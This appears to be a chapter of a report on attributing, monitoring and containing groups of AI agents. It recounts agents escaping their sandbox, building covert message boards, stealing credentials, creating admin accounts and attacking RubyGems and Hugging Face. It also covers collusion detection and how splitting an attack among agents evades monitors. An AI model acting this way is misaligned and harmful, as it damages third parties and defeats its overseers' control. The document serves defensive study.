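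The better evidence came from a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the wiki agents and the RubyGems agents accessed 49 of the same files, and that 1,397 packages mentioned a page-fetching service that the wiki agents also used heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this overlap the most convincing part of the case because OpenAI has confirmed that it ran the wiki agents. Researchers did not describe the wiki activity until September, so an impostor in May is unlikely to have known to imitate it.

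In a statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents used RubyGems to reach the internet, but described their tasks as "benign". The statement does not address the researchers' more serious claim, that the agents tried to steal users' access keys. RubyGems found no evidence that any such attempt succeeded, and said it could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages. The claim of attempted theft therefore rests on the researchers' analysis of the packages, which they made without access to OpenAI's internal records.

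Kitts and colleagues understood from people around RubyGems that OpenAI had never told the registry about the attack. Willison argues that, if this is true, OpenAI either could not find the attack in its logs or found it and kept quiet. Poor records would make the first explanation more plausible. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company has been searching about 50 petabytes of data to find out what its agents did. If every outgoing request had carried an identifier for the run that produced it, a victim could have quoted the identifier and OpenAI could have looked up the run.

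Other sites had to investigate themselves what had happened. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes test edits, failed attempts to break into a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. In October, the foundation could still say only that it believed the agents were OpenAI's. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval for these agents.

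### One delegation, step by step

Companies that don't share a database can use digital signatures to share a reliable record. A retailer, for example, keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. It signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since.

Suppose the retailer wants its agent to restock through the broker:

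1. The retailer signs a grant that names its agent's identifier and public key. The grant allows purchases of up to $500 each and $20,000 a day, from listed suppliers, until Friday.
2. The retailer's agent signs a narrower permission for the broker's agent. It covers one order of up to $500 from one supplier and expires in an hour. The agent attaches the original grant.
3. The supplier's software checks the chain back to the retailer. Every signature must be valid, no permission may exceed the one before it, and none may have expired. The broker's agent must also prove that it holds the key named in the permission, or a thief could use a copy.
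4. The supplier signs a receipt that includes the order number and the identifiers of all three agents, and sends it back through the broker. Each firm keeps a copy, so a later investigator can match their logs.
5. The permission expires after an hour. If the retailer wants to withdraw it sooner, it adds the permission to a list of cancelled ones, which the supplier's software has to consult before it ships.

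Ordinary software should check each agent's permissions, because a persuasive message might cause a language model to skip the check. Longer permissions are also more likely to become outdated. If a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit during a negotiation, the agent can still use an hour-long permission with the old limit until it expires, unless the seller checks whether the buyer has withdrawn it.

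Permissions that are each valid can still allow too much spending in total. If the retailer's agent gives 100 brokers' agents permission to spend $500 each, every permission is within the limit for a single order, but together they allow $50,000. Someone has to keep a running total, and the payment system is the obvious place to do it.

Signatures would stop the duplicate order only until the broker fixed its fault. If the retailer's agent signs the whole order, the broker's agent cannot drop the order number without invalidating the signature, and the supplier's software would reject the repeat. But if the broker fixes the fault and passes the number on, the signature is valid and the supplier's agent, which still ignores order numbers, ships the goods twice. A signature can show that an order is genuine, but the supplier needs a record of past orders to tell whether it is new.

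### What the available methods prove

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, three of which help with attribution. Identity binding links an agent's actions to a person or company that the law recognises. Certification supports a claim about how the agent behaves or what it can do. An agent ID distinguishes one running agent from another and can carry information about it. A marketplace needs at least identity binding, to find the owner of a troublesome agent, and agent IDs, to identify which of a company's perhaps 50 agents it needs to stop.

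The methods already in use cover parts of this.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Name that a visitor's software gives a website | Nothing by itself, since anyone can copy the name | Who sent the request |
| Developer's published list of internet addresses | The request came from the developer's servers | Whose agent sent it, and with what authority |
| Signed web request | Someone with the developer's signing key sent it | The same, unless the request adds this information |
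| Access token for a tool | An account holder or administrator gave this software access | Whether they want this particular action |
| Signed description of an agent | The publisher issued this description | Whether the description is true, and whom the agent acts for |
| Signed chain of permissions | Each party passed on authority within stated limits | Whether the agent used that authority sensibly |

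Websites mostly rely on the first three. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) gives official address lists for most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's web crawlers, but found none for Google's Gemini Deep Research. It also warns that a site cannot verify requests from Claude Code when it runs on a user's device. Sites face the same difficulty with an open-source agent running on someone's laptop.

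OpenAI's Dots, agents that work continuously for a ChatGPT subscriber, sign the requests they make from OpenAI's cloud. *How to Detect ChatGPT Dots*, a guide from Fingerprint, which sells bot detection, notes that a Dot also logs in with its owner's accounts. If a shop checks only the account, the Dot looks like an ordinary customer. The signature identifies only OpenAI, so the shop has to check both to learn that an agent is acting for that customer. Even then, it does not know what the customer told the agent to do.

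Two common protocols cover agents' other connections. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) connects agents to tools. Its authorisation rules build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users approve an app's access to their accounts. These rules were optional in the 2025 versions. An OAuth token does not protect against a confused deputy, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction still holds a valid token. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills, its address and how to authenticate to it. The publisher can sign the card, but a signature does not guarantee how the agent will behave. For example, a broker could sign an accurate card for an agent that drops order numbers.

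Neither protocol alone gives the supplier the whole chain back to the retailer. An extension of OAuth called Token Exchange can list the earlier parties in a token, but under its rules the receiver may not use them to decide whether to grant access. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation between them. This comes closer to what the supplier needs, but it works only if both sides adopt it and trust whoever vouched for the user.

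Official work is at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing standards such as OAuth. The paper outlines a possible project and sets no requirements for firms. For now, the quickest way to make all three firms use the same method is to require it in the marketplace's terms.

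None of these methods would necessarily have identified the agents at RubyGems, which made some of their requests through other companies' servers, including [RubyDoc.info], a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages. A council's website would have received those requests from RubyDoc.info's address, with no signature from OpenAI. Signatures help a site recognise agents whose operators want them recognised. To deal with other agents, the site has to restrict unsigned traffic, which also affects people with good reasons to remain anonymous.

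### Privacy, trade secrets and anonymous use

A complete record can reveal more than a counterparty needs. If the supplier's agent sees that the retailer's agent may spend up to $500, it has a reason to ask for $500. The supplier can also learn from the chain which broker the retailer uses, and possibly who its other suppliers are. The marketplace can avoid this by checking the chain itself and telling the supplier only that the order is within its limits. The firms, which already trust the marketplace with their orders, then have to trust it with this information too.

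Individuals can use a similar arrangement, in which an agent could carry a pseudonym while a trusted third party keeps the owner's name and discloses it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. The pseudonym should differ from site to site so that companies can't use it to combine their records and track the person across the web. Even so, whoever keeps the names becomes an attractive target for hackers and governments.

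How much identification a site requires should depend on what the agent will do there. Someone who sends an agent to read about an illness should not have to give a name, and a few page views pose little risk to the site. Requiring a verified owner is justified when an agent spends money or publishes code that other people will run. Because heavy reading can overload a server, a site could leave light reading anonymous and require an identifier above a certain number of requests. This approach is compatible with the Wikimedia Foundation's request that website owners be able to easily identify agents and choose how those agents use their services.

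### Who answers for each agent in the marketplace

An identifier can be traced to a company, but someone in that company still has to act. The table below shows how the marketplace could assign this work before any agent places an order. Whoever answers for an agent must explain what it did and fix the problem. This duty is separate from any legal obligation the company may have to pay.

| Agent or process | Approves | Watches | Stops | Answers |
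|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent | Head of purchasing sets suppliers and spending limits | Purchasing employee on duty | The same employee, or the marketplace by suspending the account | Retailer, through its operations director |
| Broker's agent | Broker's head of operations approves each new version | Broker's trading desk | Trading desk, or the marketplace | Broker, through its managing director |
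| Supplier's agent | Supplier's sales director sets what it may accept | Order desk | Order desk, which can also hold a shipment | Supplier, through its operations director |
| Each of the other 197 agents | Its deployer | Its deployer | Its deployer, or the marketplace | Its deployer |
| The order from start to finish | Marketplace sets the message format | Marketplace compares orders with shipments | Marketplace holds any unexplained repeat | Marketplace, through its head of operations |

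The last row is the easiest to forget. In the duplicate order, the retailer's employee would see a sensible second attempt, staff at the broker's desk would see a message go through, and staff at the supplier's desk would see an order leave on time. Unless the marketplace or someone else monitors the whole order, they could all do their jobs and still not notice that it shipped twice.

Each entry should include a deputy and a telephone number that works at night. If an outside vendor runs the retailer's agent, the table should also show which of the two joint deployers can stop it. The firms should update the table whenever someone leaves, because an agent can keep running long after its owner has changed jobs.

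### When naming an owner is fair

A table like this can also set someone up to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

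One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only the command to close it, not its actual position. The operators made mistakes and took much of the early blame, although the control room's design had misled them.

The retailer's purchasing employee could end up in the same position. Suppose the employee sees the message "no confirmation received" with an option to resend the order, and approves it, as the retailer's instructions recommend. The order number is missing in the broker's system and the check is missing in the supplier's, so the employee can't see either problem. But the log would show one human approval just before a loss of $300,000.

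It is better to separate the duty to act from the blame for the outcome than to name only companies. Naming only companies would avoid a scapegoat, but it could also leave an agent running while several departments each wait for another to act. The employee has a duty to watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong. The retailer answers for the decision to deploy it, and the executive who could have refused or delayed that decision should answer for it inside the company.

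Naming an employee as the person who answers for an agent is fair if a competent person could do the job. The employee must be able to see what the agent did, check it against something other than the agent's own report, and stop the agent without anyone else's permission. The workload must leave time to think. The employee also needs a way to object to the agent's limits before launch, and must not lose a bonus for stopping the agent over a false alarm.

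The retailer can test some of this with an unannounced drill. An agent that places a $500 order every 20 seconds will place 30 more, worth $15,000, while its owner spends ten minutes looking for the right login. If a trained employee needs ten minutes in the drill, the retailer should either provide a faster control or accept responsibility for those 30 orders.

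## Monitoring groups of agents in operation

A fast way to stop an agent is useful only if someone notices in time that it needs stopping. This requires three kinds of data: what each agent does, what agents send one another, and totals for the whole environment. The duplicate order would have shown up only in the second and third kinds.

### What to watch at each level

The table lists what to watch, who can see it and what to do first.

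| Level | What to watch | Failure it can reveal | Who can see it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | Tool calls, spending, attempts to exceed permissions | An agent that oversteps its authority, loops or obeys planted text | Its deployer, and the developer if it hosts the model | Pause the agent and review its actions |
| Exchanges | Missing details, circular conversations, instructions that agents copy onward | Lost information, false reports, spreading instructions | Each party sees its own half; the operator sees both if messages pass through its software | Hold the message; isolate agents that received a spreading instruction |
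| Whole environment | Request volume | Many agents retrying at once | Environment operator | Rate limit |
| Whole environment | Price movements | Collusion, or many agents switching together | Operator, and anyone else if prices are public | Human review |
| Whole environment | Repeated identical actions | Duplicate orders, or a correlated failure among agents on one model | Environment operator | Automatic pause on those actions |
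| Whole environment | New links between agents | A channel that nobody approved | Operator, or whoever runs the agents' machines | Isolate the link, then review |

The responses differ in how much they interrupt an agent's work. A rate limit slows the agent down, and a pause stops it. Isolation cuts its links to other agents, which is the better choice when the danger is what it might pass on to them.

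Monitoring exchanges between agents requires comparing messages as well as reading each one. The broker's agent received an order that included a number, then sent an order without it. Each message could pass a check by itself, but software that compared the two would immediately detect the missing number.

New connections are easy to overlook. Anderson reports that OpenAI's agents built a message board before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI cleared it without detecting what it was, and that the agents later set it up again. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for those tests. A list of new connections might have exposed the board both times.

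A company that runs every agent can collect all the data in the table. The marketplace's operator can see orders and prices, but not what the broker's agent does on the broker's own computers. On the open internet, nobody sees the totals. A developer can compare all the accounts that use its model, but not those that use a competitor's. In *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it wants to fund research on detection methods that work across several owners with such partial views.

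### Why watching one agent at a time is not enough

Suppose each of the marketplace's 200 agents takes about 60 actions an hour, with a standard deviation of 20, and the monitor raises an alert when any agent reaches 120. A shared fault then raises every agent's rate to 90. No agent triggers an alert, because 90 is only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. But the marketplace's total rises from 12,000 to 18,000 actions an hour. If the agents vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 283 (20 × √200), so this rise is about 21 standard deviations.

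Real agents probably get busier at the same times of day, which makes the total vary more. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, the total's standard deviation is about 1,290, and the rise is still about 4.6 standard deviations.

Totals are much worse at revealing a fault in one agent. If a single agent jumps from 60 actions to 260, its count is 10 standard deviations above its own average, but the marketplace's total rises by less than one standard deviation.

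A total can also hide which agent is at fault. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of two agents that remove personal data from documents. Together they make 310 errors in 2,500 removals (12.4 per cent). One agent makes 10 errors in 500 removals (2 per cent) and the other makes 300 in 2,000 (15 per cent). The operator therefore needs to be able to break down every total by agent, which requires agent identifiers.

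People can also divide harm among agents deliberately, as the group GTG-1002 did in its espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operation targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The volume and pace of requests helped it establish how much of the work the AI had done on its own. This is one case, described by the company whose model the attackers used, but the useful evidence came from looking at the activity as a whole.

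In the simulation described in *Multi-Agent AI Control*, Makins, Angelini and colleagues gave several agents working in a fictional AI company's code a shared harmful goal, while a monitor judged each agent separately. The more agents coordinated, the less likely the monitor was to catch any of them. A stronger monitor missed far fewer attacks, but still missed some.

Splitting an attack among several agents can make it harder to detect. Although a monitor has more attackers to catch, each one does less that could reveal it. Suppose a monitor has a 50 per cent chance of catching one agent that carries out the whole attack. If ten agents share the work and the monitor has an independent 2 per cent chance of catching each, its chance of catching at least one is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

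One remedy is to combine weak signals from many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and judges whether they belong to one harmful project.

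In simulated traffic, this monitor caught divided attacks about 30 per cent earlier than one that read each conversation separately, and added negligible delay for about 99 per cent of traffic. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large, so a big provider might gain less. The method also requires the provider to compare different customers' conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

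Earlier detection matters because an alert raised after the harm cannot prevent it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts a flag as successful only within a window that closes when the agent carries out the harm, and gives no extra credit for flagging early. It also notes that agents working through a divided task typically do smaller harms first, such as accessing credentials. A monitor can act on these steps before the agent reaches the last one.

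### Detecting collusion from models' internal activity

Colluding agents can hide an agreement in messages that look harmless. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

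In the main task, committees of four agents voted between two options in 50 scenarios, on subjects from medicine to finance. Each scenario ran once with four honest agents and once with two members secretly instructed to steer the vote towards the worse option. The researchers used these runs to train a probe, a simple formula that converts an agent's activations into a score, which tends to be higher for colluding agents.

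They then tried five ways of judging the whole group. One subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest:

(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 − (*s*₃ + *s*₄)/2

Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0 give a gap of 0.7, while four scores of 0.5 give a gap of zero. A large gap suggests that two agents are doing something the others are not. But this version assumes that exactly two of the four collude, which an operator would not know in advance.

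Rose and colleagues tested the probes on new tasks without retraining them. In 20 of 40 runs of a blackjack game, one player colluded with another by using coded table talk to tell it which cards remained. With the best method for each model, a colluding run had a higher probe score than an honest one at least 99 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples of collusion from the committee task, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

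The probes did less well on 72 runs of six other kinds of task, such as code review and news framing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest runs, the best method caught only 38 per cent of the colluding ones. If one group in 1,000 colluded, a check of 100,000 groups at these rates would flag 38 colluding groups and about 1,000 honest ones.

The researchers had also told these agents to collude, and agents that start colluding on their own may differ internally. In another test, pairs of agents reviewed each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than chance at identifying these rounds. The best method ranked such a round above an honest one 73 per cent of the time.

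Reading the agents' explanations would have helped even less, because the agents described the coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues say they do not yet know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

Probes also need access to a model's internals. A company that hosts open-weight models can have this access, but a marketplace cannot get it for agents owned by 200 different firms. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) calls such access infeasible across owners. It also finds gaps in two methods that use only visible behaviour. One was tested in settings without tools, and the other was not tested against agents that adapt to avoid detection.

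### Measuring coordination from behaviour

An operator without access to models' internals can still look for patterns in what agents do. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measured such patterns in a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know the group's size, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps overshooting, so they need to respond differently from one another.

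Riedl ran 600 groups, 200 under each of three sets of instructions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received an invented personality, and some received a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of his measures compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the agents' separate guesses predict it:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

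Here *V* is the group's error and *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* shows that the group's error follows a pattern that the separate guesses do not explain. The measure can miss coordination among agents that behave alike, because the sum counts their shared information several times.

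Taken together, the groups showed such patterns under all three sets of instructions. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error. This measure was reliably above zero only for agents told to think about the others, which suggests they had settled into a common approach. However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions.

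The measure is much less useful for judging a single group. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups gave a significant result on their own, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent that chance alone should produce at the threshold used. The strong evidence came from pooling hundreds of groups, but a marketplace has only one group to test. Riedl also tested only one game, and his measures of pairs and triplets would miss patterns that involve more agents.

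Coordination is also often desirable, so the measure could rise either because sellers are fixing prices or because three firms' agents are handling orders well together. A marketplace could apply the measure to public prices to decide which sellers to examine, but it would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

### How many alerts people can review

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. The marketplace's 200 agents, at 60 actions an hour each, take 12,000 actions an hour. Suppose 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Each hour then brings:

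- 1.2 harmful actions, of which the monitor catches about 1.1;
- 11,998.8 harmless actions, of which it flags about 120;
- about 121 alerts in total, of which about one is real.

Checking these alerts at three minutes each would take six hours of work for every hour the marketplace operates. The monitor would still miss about three harmful actions a day. A single reviewer can check 20 alerts an hour, so about 800 would be waiting after an eight-hour shift. The last alert in that queue would wait 40 hours, and the goods might have shipped by then. Reid and colleagues describe this problem as oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

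Catching every harmful action would barely change the workload. Reducing the false alert rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would cut the workload to about 13 alerts an hour, or 39 minutes of work. But raising the alert threshold to achieve this would usually make the monitor miss more harmful actions.

### Ways to reduce the load

The table compares four remedies. The workloads are illustrative and assume that related alerts come in cases of ten, each taking six minutes to review, and that 5 per cent of actions are irreversible.

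| Remedy | Review work per hour of operation | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group related alerts | About 73 minutes | Shared records and software to match alerts | One wrong decision can dismiss ten alerts |
| Review only irreversible actions | About 18 minutes | Staff must classify every type of action | Nobody reviews harm among the other 95 per cent |
| Require a second monitor, on another model, to agree | About 7 minutes if errors are independent; about three hours if it repeats half the false alerts | Running and testing another model | It can reject real alerts |
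| Set automatic limits | None for the block itself, but staff must handle disputed cases | Delays to legitimate orders | Harm below the limit goes through |

Grouping alerts works best when many of them have the same cause. If 50 agents retry because one service is down, a reviewer can deal with the resulting alerts together. But software that groups alerts by superficial similarity may put a real attack among harmless retries, so reviewers should open a few alerts from each group instead of relying on a summary.

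Reviewing only irreversible actions focuses attention where mistakes do the most harm, but the marketplace has to choose the right moment for review. An order can be reversed until the goods ship, so under this rule a reviewer would check the shipment rather than the repeat order, and would need to see both orders at that point. Reversible actions can also add up to serious harm, as when many small purchases exhaust a budget.

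The benefit of adding a second monitor on a different model depends on how the marketplace combines the two. If the monitors err independently, requiring both to flag an action cuts false alerts to about one an hour, but the pair catches only 81 per cent of harmful actions. If either can raise an alert, they catch 99 per cent, but reviewers get about 240 alerts an hour. In practice the monitors will share some errors, so the marketplace should measure both rates by planting known harmful actions among ordinary ones.

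Anderson warns that adding another model to grade agents during training does not solve the problem. If bad behaviour still earns a high reward, agents may learn to do it more subtly. He also says it is unclear whether harmful ideas that spread among agents could reach the monitors. Using a different model as the monitor reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the monitor still has to read the agents' messages.

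Automatic limits are the only remedy here that can act as fast as the agents. The marketplace could cap each agent at 120 actions an hour and hold any order that matches the buyer, item and quantity of one placed in the past hour. The hold would have caught the duplicate order even without an order number. However, it would also delay a retailer that wanted two identical orders, so someone must be available to release held orders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of research to fund includes limits on action rates and circuit breakers, which automatically halt unstable activity. Operators therefore have little evidence to guide their choice of thresholds and should test them on past traffic first.

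Pausing an agent can also cause the failure the pause is meant to prevent. If the marketplace pauses the supplier's agent, confirmations stop, and the retailer's agent may time out and order again. Other buyers' agents may do the same, leaving a queue of repeat orders for the supplier's agent to process when it restarts. The marketplace should tell senders that the agent is paused, hold their orders and remove duplicates before restarting it. It should then release the remaining orders gradually to avoid another surge. The firms can test this before launch by pausing the supplier's agent during an order and counting how many times the goods ship.

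## Containing and investigating an incident

When monitoring shows that agents are doing harm, someone has to stop them, find out what happened and fix the cause before restarting anything. With a single agent, shutting down its machine may be enough. In a group, other agents may continue the same work using passwords and notes the stopped agent left behind. The response therefore has to cover everything the agents shared, and it has to begin before anyone can fully explain the incident.

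### The order of work

Suppose the marketplace discovers that the supplier has shipped the retailer's order twice. The firms would respond in roughly this order:

1. Stop further harm. The marketplace holds every repeat order that comes through the broker, and the supplier holds any shipment that has not yet left.
2. Withdraw credentials. The retailer cancels the permission it gave the broker's agent, so that nobody can use a copy to place another order.
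3. Preserve records before resetting anything. Each firm copies its logs and notes which version of its agent was running. If the broker installed an update first, it could lose the version that dropped the order number.
4. Find every agent that shared the environment. The broker's agent may have dropped numbers from other buyers' orders too, and other suppliers' agents may not check them.
5. Warn affected parties. Those buyers and suppliers need to look for duplicate shipments of their own.
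6. Investigate. The firms compare their logs to find where the order number disappeared and why nobody stopped the second shipment.
7. Repair. The broker's agent has to pass on the number, and the supplier's agent has to check it.
8. Retest. The three firms repeat their tests with late confirmations before the marketplace lifts its hold.

These steps overlap. If agents have stolen passwords, responders may have to warn other companies within minutes, because only the company that controls an account can lock it. Stopping an agent by deleting its machine can also destroy evidence stored in its files. Responders can usually avoid this by disconnecting the machine from the network, copying its storage and then shutting it down.

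Stopping one agent in a group achieves little if it has already passed its work to others. If the agents communicate through a shared channel, deleting it may destroy the best record of who did what, and the agents may set up another. It is safer to block new messages, copy the whole channel and only then remove it. OpenAI ran into all of these difficulties in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

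### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

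Trouble was more likely in this setting because OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and because many of the tasks seem to have had no solution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

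OpenAI had disabled the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the products' safety instructions and "auto-review", which has a second model check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had used it mainly for internal coding work and was not running it on these tests. But the research network's ordinary security monitoring was on, and raised two alerts in the two weeks before the attack.

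The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report with those from the outside investigation.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages and reach the internet. An internal OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of a shared software store. |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to ExploitGym and find the agents' message board, but advise that the test can continue. |
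| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store fail. Staff discover the unauthorised access, take the store offline and cancel the agents' credentials. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI switches to a rebuilt store and resumes its tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards. |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production servers. |
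| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An alert leads staff to start stopping ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal model. |
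| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the same model family. |

From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part, though some only briefly. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained credentials for several of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

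Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without help from OpenAI. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. It found that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but saw no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face called the attacker "the agent" in that reconstruction, so hundreds of agents may have looked like one to the company.

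OpenAI was much slower to recognise what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to activity by its agents on its own systems that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials and had found OpenAI's server name and the same account in its own investigation.

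The two companies connected their investigations within a day by comparing these details. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident the next day, on 21 July. After the RubyGems attack, outside researchers took four months to assemble a public case against OpenAI's agents. A responder who finds another company's credentials should therefore contact that company immediately and include technical details it can compare with its own logs.

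### Why the early responses failed

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before the attack. On 27 June its staff traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using a message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

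The monitoring worked on 27 June, and the failure was mainly one of judgement. This weakens one of OpenAI's more reassuring claims, that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Even if the estimate is right, an alert helps only if the people who receive it are willing to stop the test.

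OpenAI has since made pausing the default. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It is defining severity levels and required responses for a set of behaviours, now including unauthorised coordination between agents.

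Pausing on weak evidence will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but the events of 19 July suggest that waiting can be worse. The alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, took control of a machine that hosted the shared store, and created a new administrator account. Under the new targets, staff would have had about an hour to decide whether to pause the runs.

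Removing a shared channel may not end the conduct. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaw it had found and started a new, empty store, but by the evening of 8 July the agents had new message boards. Emptying the store did not change what the internal model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access were available, and found that serious unauthorised communication had increased sharply over one training run.

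Investigators may also have lost some evidence in the rebuild. OpenAI says that it preserved the old store's storage before replacing it, but Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI as saying that the switch erased every message on the old board. Both could be true if OpenAI kept an offline copy but started the new store empty. Either way, the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch and none of the messages posted between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI's leaders did not understand at the time why the board mattered, so nobody had a strong reason to study it before restarting the tests.

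The attack also continued after its apparent leaders stopped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at almost the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the most important coordinators. Neither report explains why. Activity fell sharply, but according to OpenAI's timeline, other agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code almost a day later. These agents already had the credentials and methods that earlier agents had shared.

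Agents can also inherit access from others that have stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a key left over from the earlier activity and used it to create new administrator credentials. Deleting the accounts the agents made is not enough, because anyone with the key can make more. Responders also have to replace the key, and should assume that every agent with access to a shared channel has copied whatever was posted there.

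OpenAI's response after 19 July was much broader. By the end of 20 July, staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages, and blocked all new runs of ExploitGym. OpenAI also cut the research environment's outgoing connections and later removed the shared store from it. On 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work with this family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still receiving a little traffic. Keeping a complete, up-to-date list of running agents before the incident would have made it easier to find every version still in use.

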